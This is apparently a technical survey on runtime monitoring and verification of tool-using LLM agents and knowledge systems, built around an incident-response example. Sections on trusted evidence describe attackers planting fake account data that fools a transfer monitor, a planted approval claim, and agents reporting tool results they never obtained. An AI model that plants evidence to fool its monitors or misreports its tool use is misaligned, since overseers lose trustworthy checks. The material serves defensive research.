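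| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Events from both sources, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

The unsafe report that went out was about incident B. In the last configuration, the monitor never received an approval, so it blocked every report. A count of unsafe reports alone would have rated this configuration as highly as the first. The test ran in memory on one machine, and the application attached the correct identifier before each call, so the test provides no evidence about forged identifiers or remote services. Ferrando does not claim that AgenticRV keeps concurrent tasks apart automatically.

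### Discarded events and time limits

Discarding an event can break the condition even if the event's content is irrelevant, because a limit measured in steps counts the events that reach the monitor. Filtering out diagnostic calls, as described earlier, makes an old approval look recent. Adding events has the opposite effect. In Ferrando's normal run, the approval is five steps old when the system requests the repair, and the limit is six. If an engineer started passing the monitor two model calls made between the approval and the request, the approval would be seven steps old and the monitor would reject a normal repair. Ferrando therefore treats any change to the filtering as a change to the property, which requires checking the condition again.

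Some rules can be checked correctly even after irrelevant events are filtered out of the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* dropped every step without a relevant event from one set of recorded traces. This was safe because the rules depended only on whether an approval had come at any earlier point. For rules with a time window, such as "consent less than 24 hours old", the study kept the actual clock times. If the incident-response system measured the age of an approval in hours, extra or missing diagnostic events would not change that age.

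### Unknown is not the same as false

Monitors for temporal logic usually treat a proposition that is absent from an event as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this can cause a false alarm. In the paper's simulation, a rover inspecting barrels of nuclear waste must not abandon its mission unless there is gamma radiation. In the example run, there was gamma radiation and the rover correctly turned back. But the monitor could not distinguish gamma from alpha and beta radiation, so "gamma" was missing from its input and a standard monitor would report a violation.

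Ferrando and Malvone solve this by grouping the propositions that the monitor cannot tell apart. A group is true only if all its members are true, and false only if all are false. Otherwise its value is unknown. In the example, gamma was true while alpha and beta were false, so the monitor does not report a violation. It can also report "undefined" when no further events could settle the question. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever such a monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would report the same. However, the monitor with grouped propositions reaches a definite verdict less often.

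The incident-response system has the same problem if its connection to the approval service fails, because no approval event arrives whether or not someone approved the repair. A gate that requires an approval event blocks the repair in either case, but the system should tell the operator that the connection failed, not that approval is missing. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of sync if events fail to reach it, so that the monitor does not silently continue from an outdated state.

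### Two monitors with different inputs

No single monitor has to receive all the information. In Ferrando's main experiment, the Reelay monitor checked the order and age of approvals and checkpoints, and received only true-or-false values and the name of the action. A second monitor received only the destination and text of each report. It allowed a short list of destinations and rejected any text containing a particular marker for a secret key. Ferrando ran seven scripted scenarios with each combination of monitors. Each set of runs contained 34 requests, six of them unsafe.

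| Monitors switched on | Unsafe requests that got through | Safe requests stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| neither | all 6 | none |
| the Reelay monitor | 2 | none |
| the report monitor | 2 | none |
| the two together | none | none |

When used alone, Reelay let through a report to a forbidden destination because it received no information about the destination. It also let through a report containing a secret that the application had wrongly classified as harmless, because Reelay received only the classification and not the text. The report monitor caught both reports but missed the two repairs with a missing or outdated approval.

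The experiment shows that checking these requirements takes both monitors. It does not show how often they would fail together in practice, because Ferrando wrote both the scenarios and the rules, no language model chose the actions, and a fixed marker is much easier to find than secrets in general.

Ferrando measured the cost of the framework separately, on a laptop-class processor with monitors that answered immediately.

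| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| One-step LangGraph run without AgenticRV | 0.22 ms |
| The same run with the adapter | 0.92 ms |
| The same run with the adapter and one monitor | 1.33 ms |
| Guarded tool call with no monitors | 0.30 ms |
| Guarded tool call with one monitor | 0.57 ms |
| Guarded tool call with eight monitors | 1.17 ms |

The run took about six times as long with one monitor, but it involved almost no other work. An extra millisecond would hardly matter next to a call to a language model, which can take seconds. Selecting fewer fields also saves time. For a 256-kilobyte event, passing only the header took 0.13 ms longer than discarding the event, while passing the whole event took 0.25 ms longer. The measurements exclude Reelay's own computation, monitors on other machines, network delays and concurrent requests, so they give a lower limit on the time monitoring would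 add in a real deployment.

### Trusted evidence

The sufficiency condition assumes that the events are true. A language model's statement that someone has approved a repair is not evidence of approval, so Ferrando's application code validates approvals itself. One test scenario included a claim of approval in the text sent with a report, and the monitor ignored the claim.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5 percent of traces. This happened largely because the software around the models accepted an action and a final answer in the same output, then ended the session without running the action. Among the commercial models, this accounted for 462 of the 469 traces without a tool call. The models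 are now old, and the rates apply only to that software. One model called tools in 61 percent of traces with it, but in 93.5 percent through the model's built-in tool-calling interface. Still, a monitor that treated the agents' answers as evidence would have recorded tool calls that never happened.

Even a genuine request from the model may differ from what the tool carries out. Gurram changed one argument of the first tool call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. In 157 cases, a task that had succeeded without the change failed with it because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The model's request had been correct in 152 of these cases, and a trace of the requests alone would have shown no error in them, so the event should record the arguments that the tool received.

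Attackers can also plant the evidence a monitor relies on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a rule that allows a bank transfer only to someone who appears as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The rule flagged 24 percent of harmless runs and detected 70 percent of successful attacks, compared with 44 and 79 percent for a rule that flags every unapproved transfer. But the monitor recognised account data by its format. When the researchers added one line in that format naming the attacker, 94 percent of the runs it had flagged passed as safe. For a similar rule about email recipients, the figure was 99 percent.

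They then changed the rule to count a name only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually issued. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the detection rate and the share of harmless runs flagged stayed the same. Without an attacker, the two versions gave identical results, so an ordinary test would not have shown which one was safe. The stronger rule still fails if an attacker takes over the account service. Under this rule, "approval granted for incident 12" would have no effect in the incident-response system when it appears in a log file that the diagnostic component reads.

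Recorded traces often lack the necessary evidence. The same study searched for explicit approvals in three public collections of agent runs that researchers use to test defences. It found none in 6,899 runs of AgentDojo, six in 483 runs of STAC and two in 571 records of R-Judge. None of the three had real timestamps. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn, so no one can approve an action during the run. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs contain clear permission before the change.

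The study proposes recording twelve fields for every event:

- the time, the actor and the session
- the tool, the action, the object it affects and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far to trust that source
- the identifier of the approval
- the state before and after the event

### Privacy

More evidence makes monitoring more accurate but exposes more data. AgenticRV's projections limit this exposure. For example, its temporal monitor needs confirmation that an approval is valid but does not receive the credential that proves it. The projections control only what passes through the interface, so they do not protect against a malicious monitor that runs in the same process and can read the data directly.

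The problem is harder when the monitor belongs to someone else, such as an auditor who checks a bank or a hospital. If the organisation ran the monitor itself, outsiders would have to trust its verdicts. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, use cryptography to avoid this. In each round the organisation sends one encrypted message, from which the auditor learns only whether the data so far violate the rule. A second version also hides the rule from the organisation, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour to the measurement. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) has the same aim for cyber-physical systems, and there both sides learn a single number measuring how well the trace meets the requirement.

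*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier cryptographic methods often cause delays of tens of minutes, though Henzinger and colleagues report a few hundred milliseconds for some specifications. The 2026 method divides the monitor among several computers. To hide the value 200, for example, the system could send 150, 210 and 96 to three computers. These add up to 456, which leaves a remainder of 200 when divided by 256, but any two of them reveal nothing about the value. Each computer can add up its own shares, but the computers must exchange messages to multiply or compare hidden values. Most test scenarios took well under a second per step.

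This privacy depends on the computers not pooling all their shares. Karimi and colleagues say in one part of their paper that at least one computer must be honest, and in another that a majority must be. Their method and that of Henzinger and colleagues also assume that every party follows the protocol. Neither method checks whether the input data are true, so a hospital that enters false figures can still receive a favourable verdict.

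## Checking the facts, rules and memories a component holds

An accurate trace shows what a component did, but the component may have acted on something false. Suppose the diagnostic component of the incident-response system holds the statement "the disk of server 12 is full". There are three separate things to check:

- Consistency: whether the statement contradicts anything else the component holds.
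- Support: whether a source, such as a sensor reading or a log, backs the statement.
- Truth: whether the disk is in fact full.

A program can check whether a statement such as "the disk is full" is consistent by inspecting only the stored knowledge, and can check its support by tracing it back to its source. Checking its truth requires examining the disk itself. If a stuck sensor always reads 100 percent, the statement can be consistent and supported even when the disk is half empty.

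### Four anomalies in a rule base

The oldest checks of this kind deal with explicit if-then rules. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, define four anomalies that a program can search for. Their definitions use two terms. A permissible input is any combination of facts that users or sensors could supply, unless an expert has declared it impossible. A final conclusion is an output the system exists to produce, such as a repair.

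| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Some permissible inputs lead to conclusions that cannot hold together | "If the disk is full, delete old logs" and "if auditors use the server, keep all logs" |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes no final conclusion for any permissible inputs | "If the disk is full, alert the storage team" and "if the disk is full and it is a weekend, alert the storage team" |
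| Circularity | Rules can trigger one another in an endless loop | "If the database is slow, the queue is long" and "if the queue is long, the database is slow" |
| Missing cases | Some permissible inputs lead to no final conclusion | Rules for incidents of low and high urgency, but none for medium |

Preece and colleagues treat an anomaly as a sign of a possible error and leave the designer to decide whether it is one. The weekend rule does no harm as it stands, but its author may have meant to alert a different team at weekends. The circular pair is harmless if readings can supply either fact directly and the program detects when it enters a loop. Some redundant rules are deliberate shortcuts, which can cause errors if someone later changes the longer chain of rules and forgets the shortcut.

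The Rule Checker Program, built at Stanford University in 1982, compared rules in pairs. A base of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs, which a computer can process quickly. Missing cases are harder to find because the program has to check every combination of conditions, and 20 yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations. The Stanford program kept the number of combinations manageable by dividing the rules into small groups.

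Comparing pairs also misses anomalies that arise through a chain of rules:

1. If the disk is full and the database is down, the full disk is the cause.
2. If a full disk is the cause, delete old logs.
3. If auditors use the server, keep all logs.

The Stanford program reported a conflict only if the conditions of one rule included those of the other, so it would have found nothing here. KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, traces each conclusion back to the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. These sets make up the conclusion's label. The label of "delete old logs" is {disk full, database down}, and the label of "keep all logs" is {audit server}. Nothing prevents all three inputs from occurring together, so the rules conflict. But KB-Reducer has to process each rule after the rules it depends on, so when it finds a loop, it cannot go on to look for conflicts.

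### Rechecking only what a new rule touches

A component that derives rules while it runs cannot stop for a full analysis each time. The design of EVA, a checker that Lockheed began building in the 1980s, includes a structure that helps with this. Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, in *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe a connection graph, which links the conclusion of each rule to every rule that has this conclusion among its conditions. With such a graph, a program can check a new rule as follows:

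1. Link the new rule to the rules that supply its conditions and to the rules that use its conclusion.
2. Compare it with every rule that has the same conclusion or an incompatible one.
3. Follow the links forward from its conclusion. If they lead back to the new rule, there is a loop.
4. Update the labels of all conclusions reached on the way, and compare each with the labels of incompatible conclusions.
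5. If the rule introduces a new value, such as "critical" urgency, check that other rules cover it.

Suppose the diagnostic component derives the rule "if logs grow by more than a gigabyte an hour, the disk is full". The graph's links lead from "disk full" to the diagnosis and then to "delete old logs", whose label gains the set {fast log growth, database down}. The program must compare this set with the label of "keep all logs" but can ignore the rules about network cards. Even without the graph, adding a rule to a base of 500 requires only 500 new comparisons, whereas rechecking every pair would require 125,250.

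A possible conflict between rules matters only if their conditions can occur together. In one of EVA's examples, new and big things are expensive, while broken and big things are not. These rules contradict each other only for something that is new, big and broken. EVA's designers wanted the program to ask the developer whether such a thing can exist and, if not, to store that as a constraint. The system can then check incoming facts against the developer's assumption. For example, if someone has ruled out an audit server with both a full disk and a stopped database, and one appears, the system can report it before acting on either of the conflicting rules.

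EVA also uses the meanings of terms to find contradictions. For example, if one rule concludes that something is a submarine and another that it is not a ship, the contradiction can be detected only if the program includes the fact that submarines are ships. Stachowitz and colleagues had built prototypes of only some of the checkers, and they do not report how many errors these found.

### Consistent rules can still be wrong

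A rule base can be free of conflict, redundancy and loops, and cover every case, yet still give wrong answers. One that lists the network card as the cause of every fault would meet all these conditions. Meseguer and Preece (1995), in *Verification and validation of knowledge-based systems with formal specifications*, compare a consistency check to checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large to store. Such a check is useful but doesn't show whether the calculation is right.

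They therefore recommend adding properties specific to the subject area. For example, a medical system must not ignore a possible life-threatening cause, even an unlikely one. A similar rule for the incident-response system might be never to rule out a failing disk while data could be lost. A monitor can check every diagnosis against such properties.

Experts can also judge a rule by its consequences. EVA's planned rule refiner would apply a rule to known individuals and ask an expert whether the results are right. One example starts with the rule that every man can be president of the United States. The expert rejects the result for a 22-year-old and for a man born in France, so the developer adds conditions on age and birthplace. The program then tries a 37-year-old American woman, and the expert accepts her, which shows that the rule is too narrow. This check comes closer to testing whether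 a rule is true than a search for anomalies does, but it depends on the expert and on which individuals are chosen.

### Withdrawing what rests on a false premise

The definitions by Preece and colleagues assume that adding inputs never removes a conclusion. A running system often has to remove conclusions, for example when a technician finds that a sensor was broken. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, makes this possible by storing each derived fact with a justification that lists the facts used to derive it. A fact is "in" (currently accepted) if all the facts in at least one of its justifications are in, and "out" otherwise.

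In the following example, a faulty disk sensor has led to a diagnosis and a repair plan. The last column shows what happens if the system log also contains an error message about a lack of disk space.

| Entry | Justification | Before | Sensor found faulty | Sensor found faulty, log confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The sensor reads 100 percent | recorded event | in | in | in |
| B. The sensor works | assumption | in | out | out |
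| C. The database does not respond | recorded event | in | in | in |
| D. The log reports a lack of space | recorded event | absent | absent | in |
| E. The disk is full | A and B, or D | in | out | in |
| F. The full disk stopped the database | C and E | in | out | in |
| G. Plan: delete old logs | F | in | out | in |

Entry A stays in because the sensor did give that reading. The update works in three steps:

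1. Mark the withdrawn premise as out.
2. Mark every fact that currently rests on it as out, then every fact that rests on those, and so on.
3. Look for other justifications whose facts are all still in, and restore the facts that have one. Repeat until nothing changes.

When a reading is withdrawn, the system should mark every belief that depends on it as out before restoring any of them. Otherwise "the database is slow" and "the queue is long" could each justify the other after the reading that supported both was gone.

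Doyle's system also allows a justification to depend on the absence of a fact. The component might accept "the network works" as long as there is no report of a network fault. When a report arrives, the component stops accepting the statement and everything derived from it.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version (1986) stores with each fact the smallest sets of assumptions that imply it. KB-Reducer took its labels from this idea. With the log message from the last column, the label of "the disk is full" would contain two sets, {the sensor works} and {the log is reliable}. If the component stops trusting the sensor, it removes only the first set. The component can also pursue several explanations at once, such as a full disk and a failed network card, without switching back and forth. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

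Neither system can detect that the sensor is faulty. If the log reports plenty of free space while the sensor reads 100 percent, the justifications show what each statement is based on, but the component still needs a policy for choosing between them. Belief revision is the formal study of this choice. Under its classical theory, a component always accepts the new information and gives up something older, which would be a mistake if the new information came from an unreliable source. *SoK*, the survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points to a variant called credibility-limited revision, which can reject new information. It found no work that applies this variant to keeping a collection of published fact-checks up to date.

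Withdrawing the plan also does not bring back logs that the system has already deleted. For that the operators need the checkpoint.

### Constraints, sources and expiry dates

Many systems store facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link represents a relation, such as "the payments team owns server 12". Engineers usually write constraints on these graphs in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2017. They write a "shape" that sets the conditions every entry of a certain type must meet, and a program lists the entries that do not meet them.

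| Constraint | Entry that violates it |
|---|---|
| Disk usage is between 0 and 100 percent | A usage of 340 percent |
| Urgency is low, medium or high | An urgency of "tomorrow" |
| Every server has exactly one owner | A server with no owner |
| Every diagnosis concerns a server | A diagnosis that concerns a user account |
| Every diagnosis has at least one source | A diagnosis without a source |

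EVA's design already included constraints for ranges, permitted values, minimum and maximum numbers, and types. It also compared these constraints with one another. For example, if a person's age must be between 1 and 110 and a child's between 0 and 12, the constraints are inconsistent because every child is a person, but only the child's range allows an age of 0.

Checking and reasoning treat the server without an owner differently. OWL, a common language for defining the terms in a knowledge graph, treats the missing owner as unknown, and a reasoning program would conclude that an owner exists. A SHACL checker counts the owners in the graph and reports a violation, which is better when the repair procedure has to contact the owner. However, the checker would not detect a wrong owner with a valid name.

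Requiring a source for each fact makes it possible to check whether the fact is supported. The record of a fact should identify the original source, because two notes from the same log file are only one piece of evidence. It should also include an expiry time based on how quickly the fact can change. A disk usage reading may be good for five minutes, and the name of a server's owner for months.

The justifications determine when a derived fact expires. Each justification lasts only until the first of its premises expires, and the fact lasts as long as its longest-lasting justification:

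expiry(*f*) = max over justifications *J* of *f* ( min over premises *p* in *J* of expiry(*p*) )

If the disk reading is valid until 10:05 and the database check until 10:02, a diagnosis that needs both expires at 10:02. If the repair isn't approved until 10:30, the component has to take both readings again. An expired fact counts as unknown rather than false, so the component should not conclude at 10:03 that the database is running.

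### Cases unlike any the system has seen

Rules can work for the cases their writers had in mind and fail on others. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a run-time check for this, called "prudence". The system records the cases it has processed and warns whenever a new case differs from them. In an earlier evaluation, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand and found the results very promising. Paul Compton, whose group developed this approach, returned to the subject with Angela Finlayson in *Run-Time Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (2013).

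Suppose that in every earlier incident with the diagnosis "full disk", disk usage was between 96 and 100 percent. If the component gives the same diagnosis at 71 percent, the system still outputs it but adds a warning, and a person looks at the case. The warning shows only that the case is unusual. The diagnosis may still be correct, for example because the database had reached its own storage quota. A wrong diagnosis at 98 percent causes no warning because the case looks ordinary. If the threshold is too sensitive, the system produces so many warnings that people stop reading them.

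### Checking a language model's statements against sources

Statements by a language model do not come with justifications, so a separate program has to look for support. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into individual claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Search trusted documents or data for relevant passages.
3. Determine whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
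4. Record the result together with the passage that decided it.

The first step is harder than it appears because a statement can leave out details needed to check it. For example, "The disk was full" does not specify which disk, when, or how full. A checkable version is "The main disk of server 12 had less than 1 percent free space at 02:14 on 6 October". *SoK* notes that existing tools replace references such as "it" with names, but do not specify the time span, quantity or group that a claim refers to.

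According to *SoK*, many fact-checking systems output little more than a "true" or "false" label. A reader cannot find out which document determined the label, what would have had to be different for it to change, or whether rewording the claim would have changed it. The reader therefore cannot tell wrong labels from correct ones. An explanation from the model does not solve this, because it can sound reasonable without following from the evidence.

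Two tests can expose some of these problems. In the first, an engineer removes the passage that supposedly decided the label and repeats the check. If the label stays the same and no other passage supports the claim, the removed passage did not decide the label. In the second, the engineer rewords the claim without changing its meaning, and the label should stay the same.

Even a well-documented result shows only that sources support a claim, which may still be false. *SoK* explains that professional fact-checkers mostly compare a claim with a network of accepted sources rather than directly with the world. If the operations manual lists a 500-gigabyte disk for server 12, but someone replaced it last week with one of a different size, a claim that repeats the manual is supported but false. The incident-response system can check the disk directly by querying the server, and it should do so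 before any destructive step. Planted evidence can also mislead such checks, as it misled the monitor for bank transfers.

### Disagreement between samples

Sometimes there is no source to consult. In that case a program can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. It compares meanings and ignores differences in wording:

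1. Ask the question several times with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second model usually makes this judgement. "The disk is full" and "there is no space left on the disk" belong together.
3. Let *pᵢ* be the share of answers in group *i*, and calculate *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose ten answers to "Why did the database stop?" fall into groups of seven (full disk), two (network card) and one (expired certificate):

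*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

| Groups among ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The score depends on both the number of groups and the size of the largest. Ten answers in groups of seven, two and one score higher than ten answers split evenly into two groups, even though seven agree in the first case. An engineer who cares mainly about the majority is better off checking its share directly.

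A score of 0 means that the answers agree, but they may all be wrong. If the model learned from an outdated manual that the database keeps its files on a disk that no longer exists, it can give the same wrong answer ten times. It can also repeat an error if the prompt contains the stuck sensor's reading, because every sample starts from the same false premise. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for errors that vary arbitrarily between samples, and they do not claim that it detects repeated ones.

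Ten samples can also miss a real disagreement. If the model gives a different answer one time in ten, there is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance that the different answer won't appear in ten samples. Conversely, a vague question can produce a high score even when every answer is correct under some reading. The measure is therefore most useful for deciding which statements to check against a source or show to a person first.

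### An agent's long-term memory

Many agents save notes at the end of a task and retrieve them in later ones. After the incident with the faulty sensor, the agent might save "Server 12 stops when its disk is full, and deleting logs fixes it". Weeks later this note enters the prompt alongside the manual and current readings, and nothing in it shows that it was based on readings from the faulty sensor. Sampling does not help, because all ten answers would use the same note.

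The checks described so far can be applied at three points:

- When the agent saves a note, the software stores the events behind it, marks whether the note is an observation or a conclusion, and compares it with existing notes on the same server. Text from a web page or log file should not become an instruction.
- When the agent retrieves a note, the software checks its expiry time and conditions. If the next action is destructive, the agent takes a new reading and does not rely on the note.
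- When a premise turns out to be false, the software withdraws every note that rests on it.

The third point is difficult for language models because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the prompt led to a conclusion. The software therefore has to list everything in the prompt as a source, and withdrawing one document also removes some notes that did not depend on it. This is usually acceptable, because the agent can derive a sound note again, whereas a false note that remains will affect later tasks.

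To save space, an agent may summarize ten notes in one paragraph and delete the originals. If one of the notes was false, the software can find the error only if the summary links to all ten, and can correct the summary only if it kept the other nine. The originals should therefore stay in an archive that the agent does not normally read.

### Admitting knowledge from another component

Components also exchange knowledge. Suppose the diagnostic component at another site offers the rule "if the database stops and disk usage is above 95 percent, delete logs older than seven days". The receiving component cannot see the incidents from which the other site derived the rule, and a false rule may spread further if the component passes it on. An admission procedure can have five steps:

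1. Origin. Record who produced the rule, when, and from what evidence. A digital signature proves who sent the rule but not that it is right.
2. Conditions of use. Compare the setting in which the rule arose with the local one, including software versions and the duty to keep logs. Translate the names, since "usage" may include reserved space at one site and exclude it at the other.
3. Trial. Check the rule for anomalies against the local rules, and apply it to past incidents whose causes are known. Then let it make suggestions on new incidents without acting on them.
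4. Integration. Add the rule as an assumption with its own label, so that every conclusion drawn from it lists the rule in its justification.
5. Withdrawal. If the rule proves wrong, remove the assumption and everything that rests on it, and inform any component that received the rule or its conclusions.

For the rule about logs, the second step would reveal the problem with audit servers. The trial gives only limited assurance, because a rule that is right in all 30 past incidents could still have an error rate of almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, even if future incidents resemble those.

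The closest published scheme is in Horváth's *Utilization of synthetic system intelligence as a new industrial asset* (2024). He expects companies to trade the knowledge their systems generate, in packets that combine problem-solving knowledge with the mechanisms for using it.

| Admission step | Counterpart in Horváth's scheme |
|---|---|
| Origin | Participating systems and their resources are on a register |
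| Conditions of use | The exporter attaches information about where the packet applies, and the importer decides whether it suits the task |
| Trial | The importer tests and adapts the packet after importing it |
| Integration | The importer combines the packet with its own knowledge |
| Withdrawal | None |

Horváth proposes the scheme but reports no experiment with it. He calls knowledge "proper" rather than true, meaning that it is relevant to a problem and useful in solving it. This is a broader requirement than being correctly formed, and he does not explain how a system could tell whether a piece of knowledge meets it.

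Without a withdrawal step, a producer who discovers an error has no way to reach the importers. However, Horváth's scheme includes monitoring packet traffic between systems, and a record of that traffic could serve as a list of recipients. A recipient that had kept the packet separate could then remove it. If a recipient had used the packet to train a model, it would have no single entry to remove, and its engineers would have to go back to a version from before the training.

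## Checking how a conclusion was reached

A component can hold only true facts and still draw a bad conclusion from them, so its reasoning needs checks of its own. Suppose the language model in the incident-response system writes a short explanation before it names a cause. There are three questions to ask about the explanation:

- Validity: does the conclusion follow from the stated premises?
- Truth: are the premises true?
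- Faithfulness: did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

An explanation that passes one of these tests may pass or fail either of the others. Suppose the service on server 12 is down because a network card failed. The server's disk is 40 percent full, but the disk sensor is stuck at 100 percent. The model diagnoses a full disk because its prompt contains an old ticket about a full disk, though that ticket concerns server 21. Each of the following explanations passes exactly one test.

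| Explanation | Valid | Premises true | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate and reads 100 percent, so the disk is full | yes | no | no |
| A full disk stops the service, and the service stopped, so the disk is full | no | yes | no |
| This server's disk was full last time, so it is full again | no | no | yes |

Comparing facts with sources and readings deals with truth. Validity and faithfulness need other methods.

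### Proof certificates

Validity is easiest to check when the reasoner works in formal logic, because it can output a proof certificate along with its conclusion. This is a list of statements in which each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. In this example the reasoner concludes that the repair tool may not delete logs:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
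|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors use server 12 | premise |
| 2 | If auditors use a server, it must keep its logs | premise |
| 3 | If a server must keep its logs, the repair tool may not delete them | premise |
| 4 | Server 12 must keep its logs | lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | The repair tool may not delete the logs of server 12 | lines 4 and 3 |

A small separate program, the checker, then does the following:

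1. Look up each premise in the list of accepted facts and rules.
2. For every other line, confirm that it cites only earlier lines and that the permitted rule applies to them. Here the only rule is that "A" and "if A, then B" give "B".
3. Confirm that the last line is the conclusion on which the component wants to act.

The checker need not be as capable as the reasoner because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Similarly, someone who cannot solve a difficult sudoku can still check a finished one. The reasoner may have searched through 500 rules and thousands of dead ends to find a five-line proof, but the checker only has to read those five lines, without having to search for the next rule to apply.

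A separate proof checker reduces the amount of software that engineers have to trust. They can read a checker of a few hundred lines in full, which is hardly possible for a large reasoning program. A bug in the reasoner may lead to a faulty proof, which the checker rejects, or to no proof at all. A false conclusion gets through only if a premise is false or the checker has a bug.

Some certificates are very long. If the reasoner finds an order of repairs that meets twenty constraints, the order itself is the certificate, and the checker compares it with each constraint. If the reasoner concludes that no such order exists, the certificate has to rule out every possible order. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in this way that a certain division of the whole numbers is impossible, and their proof filled about 200 terabytes. A system with a deadline may therefore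 be able to check that a particular plan is allowed, but not that every plan is ruled out.

*SoK* counts a technique as a formal method if its results can be checked independently. A derivation from if-then rules passes this test because a second tool can check it, but an attention map, which shows the parts of the input that a neural network weighted most, does not.

### Asking a solver whether a step follows

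Language models reason in ordinary sentences, which a proof checker cannot process. Several systems therefore translate each step into formulas and pass them to a solver such as Z3. The solver looks for values that make all the formulas true at once. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if such values exist and "unsat" if they do not, though it sometimes cannot decide.

*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) gives the example of a medical trial that accepts patients aged 18 or over and a patient whose note gives an age of 52. The formulas Age = 52 and Age ≥ 18 together return "sat" (satisfiable), so the patient is eligible. However, this result only shows that the note and the requirement are consistent. If the note gave no age, Age ≥ 18 alone would also return "sat", because some age satisfies it.

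To show that a claim follows from the premises, a program adds the opposite of the claim and looks for "unsat". With Age = 52 and Age < 18 the solver finds no solution, so the note does establish that the patient is old enough. In general, premises *P* entail a claim *q* exactly when *P* and ¬*q* cannot all be true. Two calls to the solver distinguish four situations:

| Premises with the claim | Premises with its opposite | Meaning |
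|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | the claim follows |
| unsat | sat | the premises contradict the claim |
| sat | sat | the premises leave the claim open |
| unsat | unsat | the premises contradict one another |

In the last situation, a program that makes only the second call would accept any claim, because every claim follows from contradictory premises.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply this method to a model's complete written reasoning, one step at a time:

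1. A language model translates the step into formulas, using the names from earlier steps where possible. It can add new names and try again up to three times.
2. Z3 tests whether the step contradicts what the program has already accepted, and then whether it follows.
3. If neither is the case, the language model suggests missing premises from the source text or from common sense. The program keeps those that are consistent with the rest and repeats the test.
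4. Optionally, a model judges whether the source supports the added premises and whether the common-sense ones are acceptable.
5. A step that fails receives one of three labels: contradiction, ungrounded or untranslatable.

In their example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model reasons that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from his birth year only once the program adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the model had concluded "at most 15", the correct label would be "ungrounded", because the premise allows every age up to 18, including those up to 15. Feng and colleagues write that this conclusion would contradict the premise. The distinction matters when repairing the reasoning, because a contradiction requires giving something up, while an ungrounded step may only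 need more evidence.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The fourth column follows from their other figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic exercises (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
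| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues' description of a pass as a strong predictor of a correct answer holds for the logic exercises, but for the biomedical questions a pass raises the chance of a correct answer by only about four percentage points over a fail. In both biomedicine and tax law, most correct answers came with reasoning that failed, usually because a step lacked sufficient grounds. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for missing premises, at most 3.3 percent of the reasoning passed on any dataset, which shows how many premises ordinary arguments leave unstated.

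The model also received the list of errors and revised its reasoning. The share of reasoning that passed then rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two points. The revision mostly improved the written argument without changing the answer.

### Checking each step before the next

VeriCoT starts only when the reasoning is complete. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one, so that an early error cannot spread. The model has to list the premises of the step, any background knowledge it uses, and the conclusion. The step then receives a score:

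score = *λ* · fidelity + (1 − *λ*) · verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and everything is consistent, and otherwise 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the opposite follows or translation fails repeatedly, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can establish neither the conclusion nor its opposite. The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. If the score or the running average falls below a set limit, the program discards the step, sends the model a description of the error and requests a new step.

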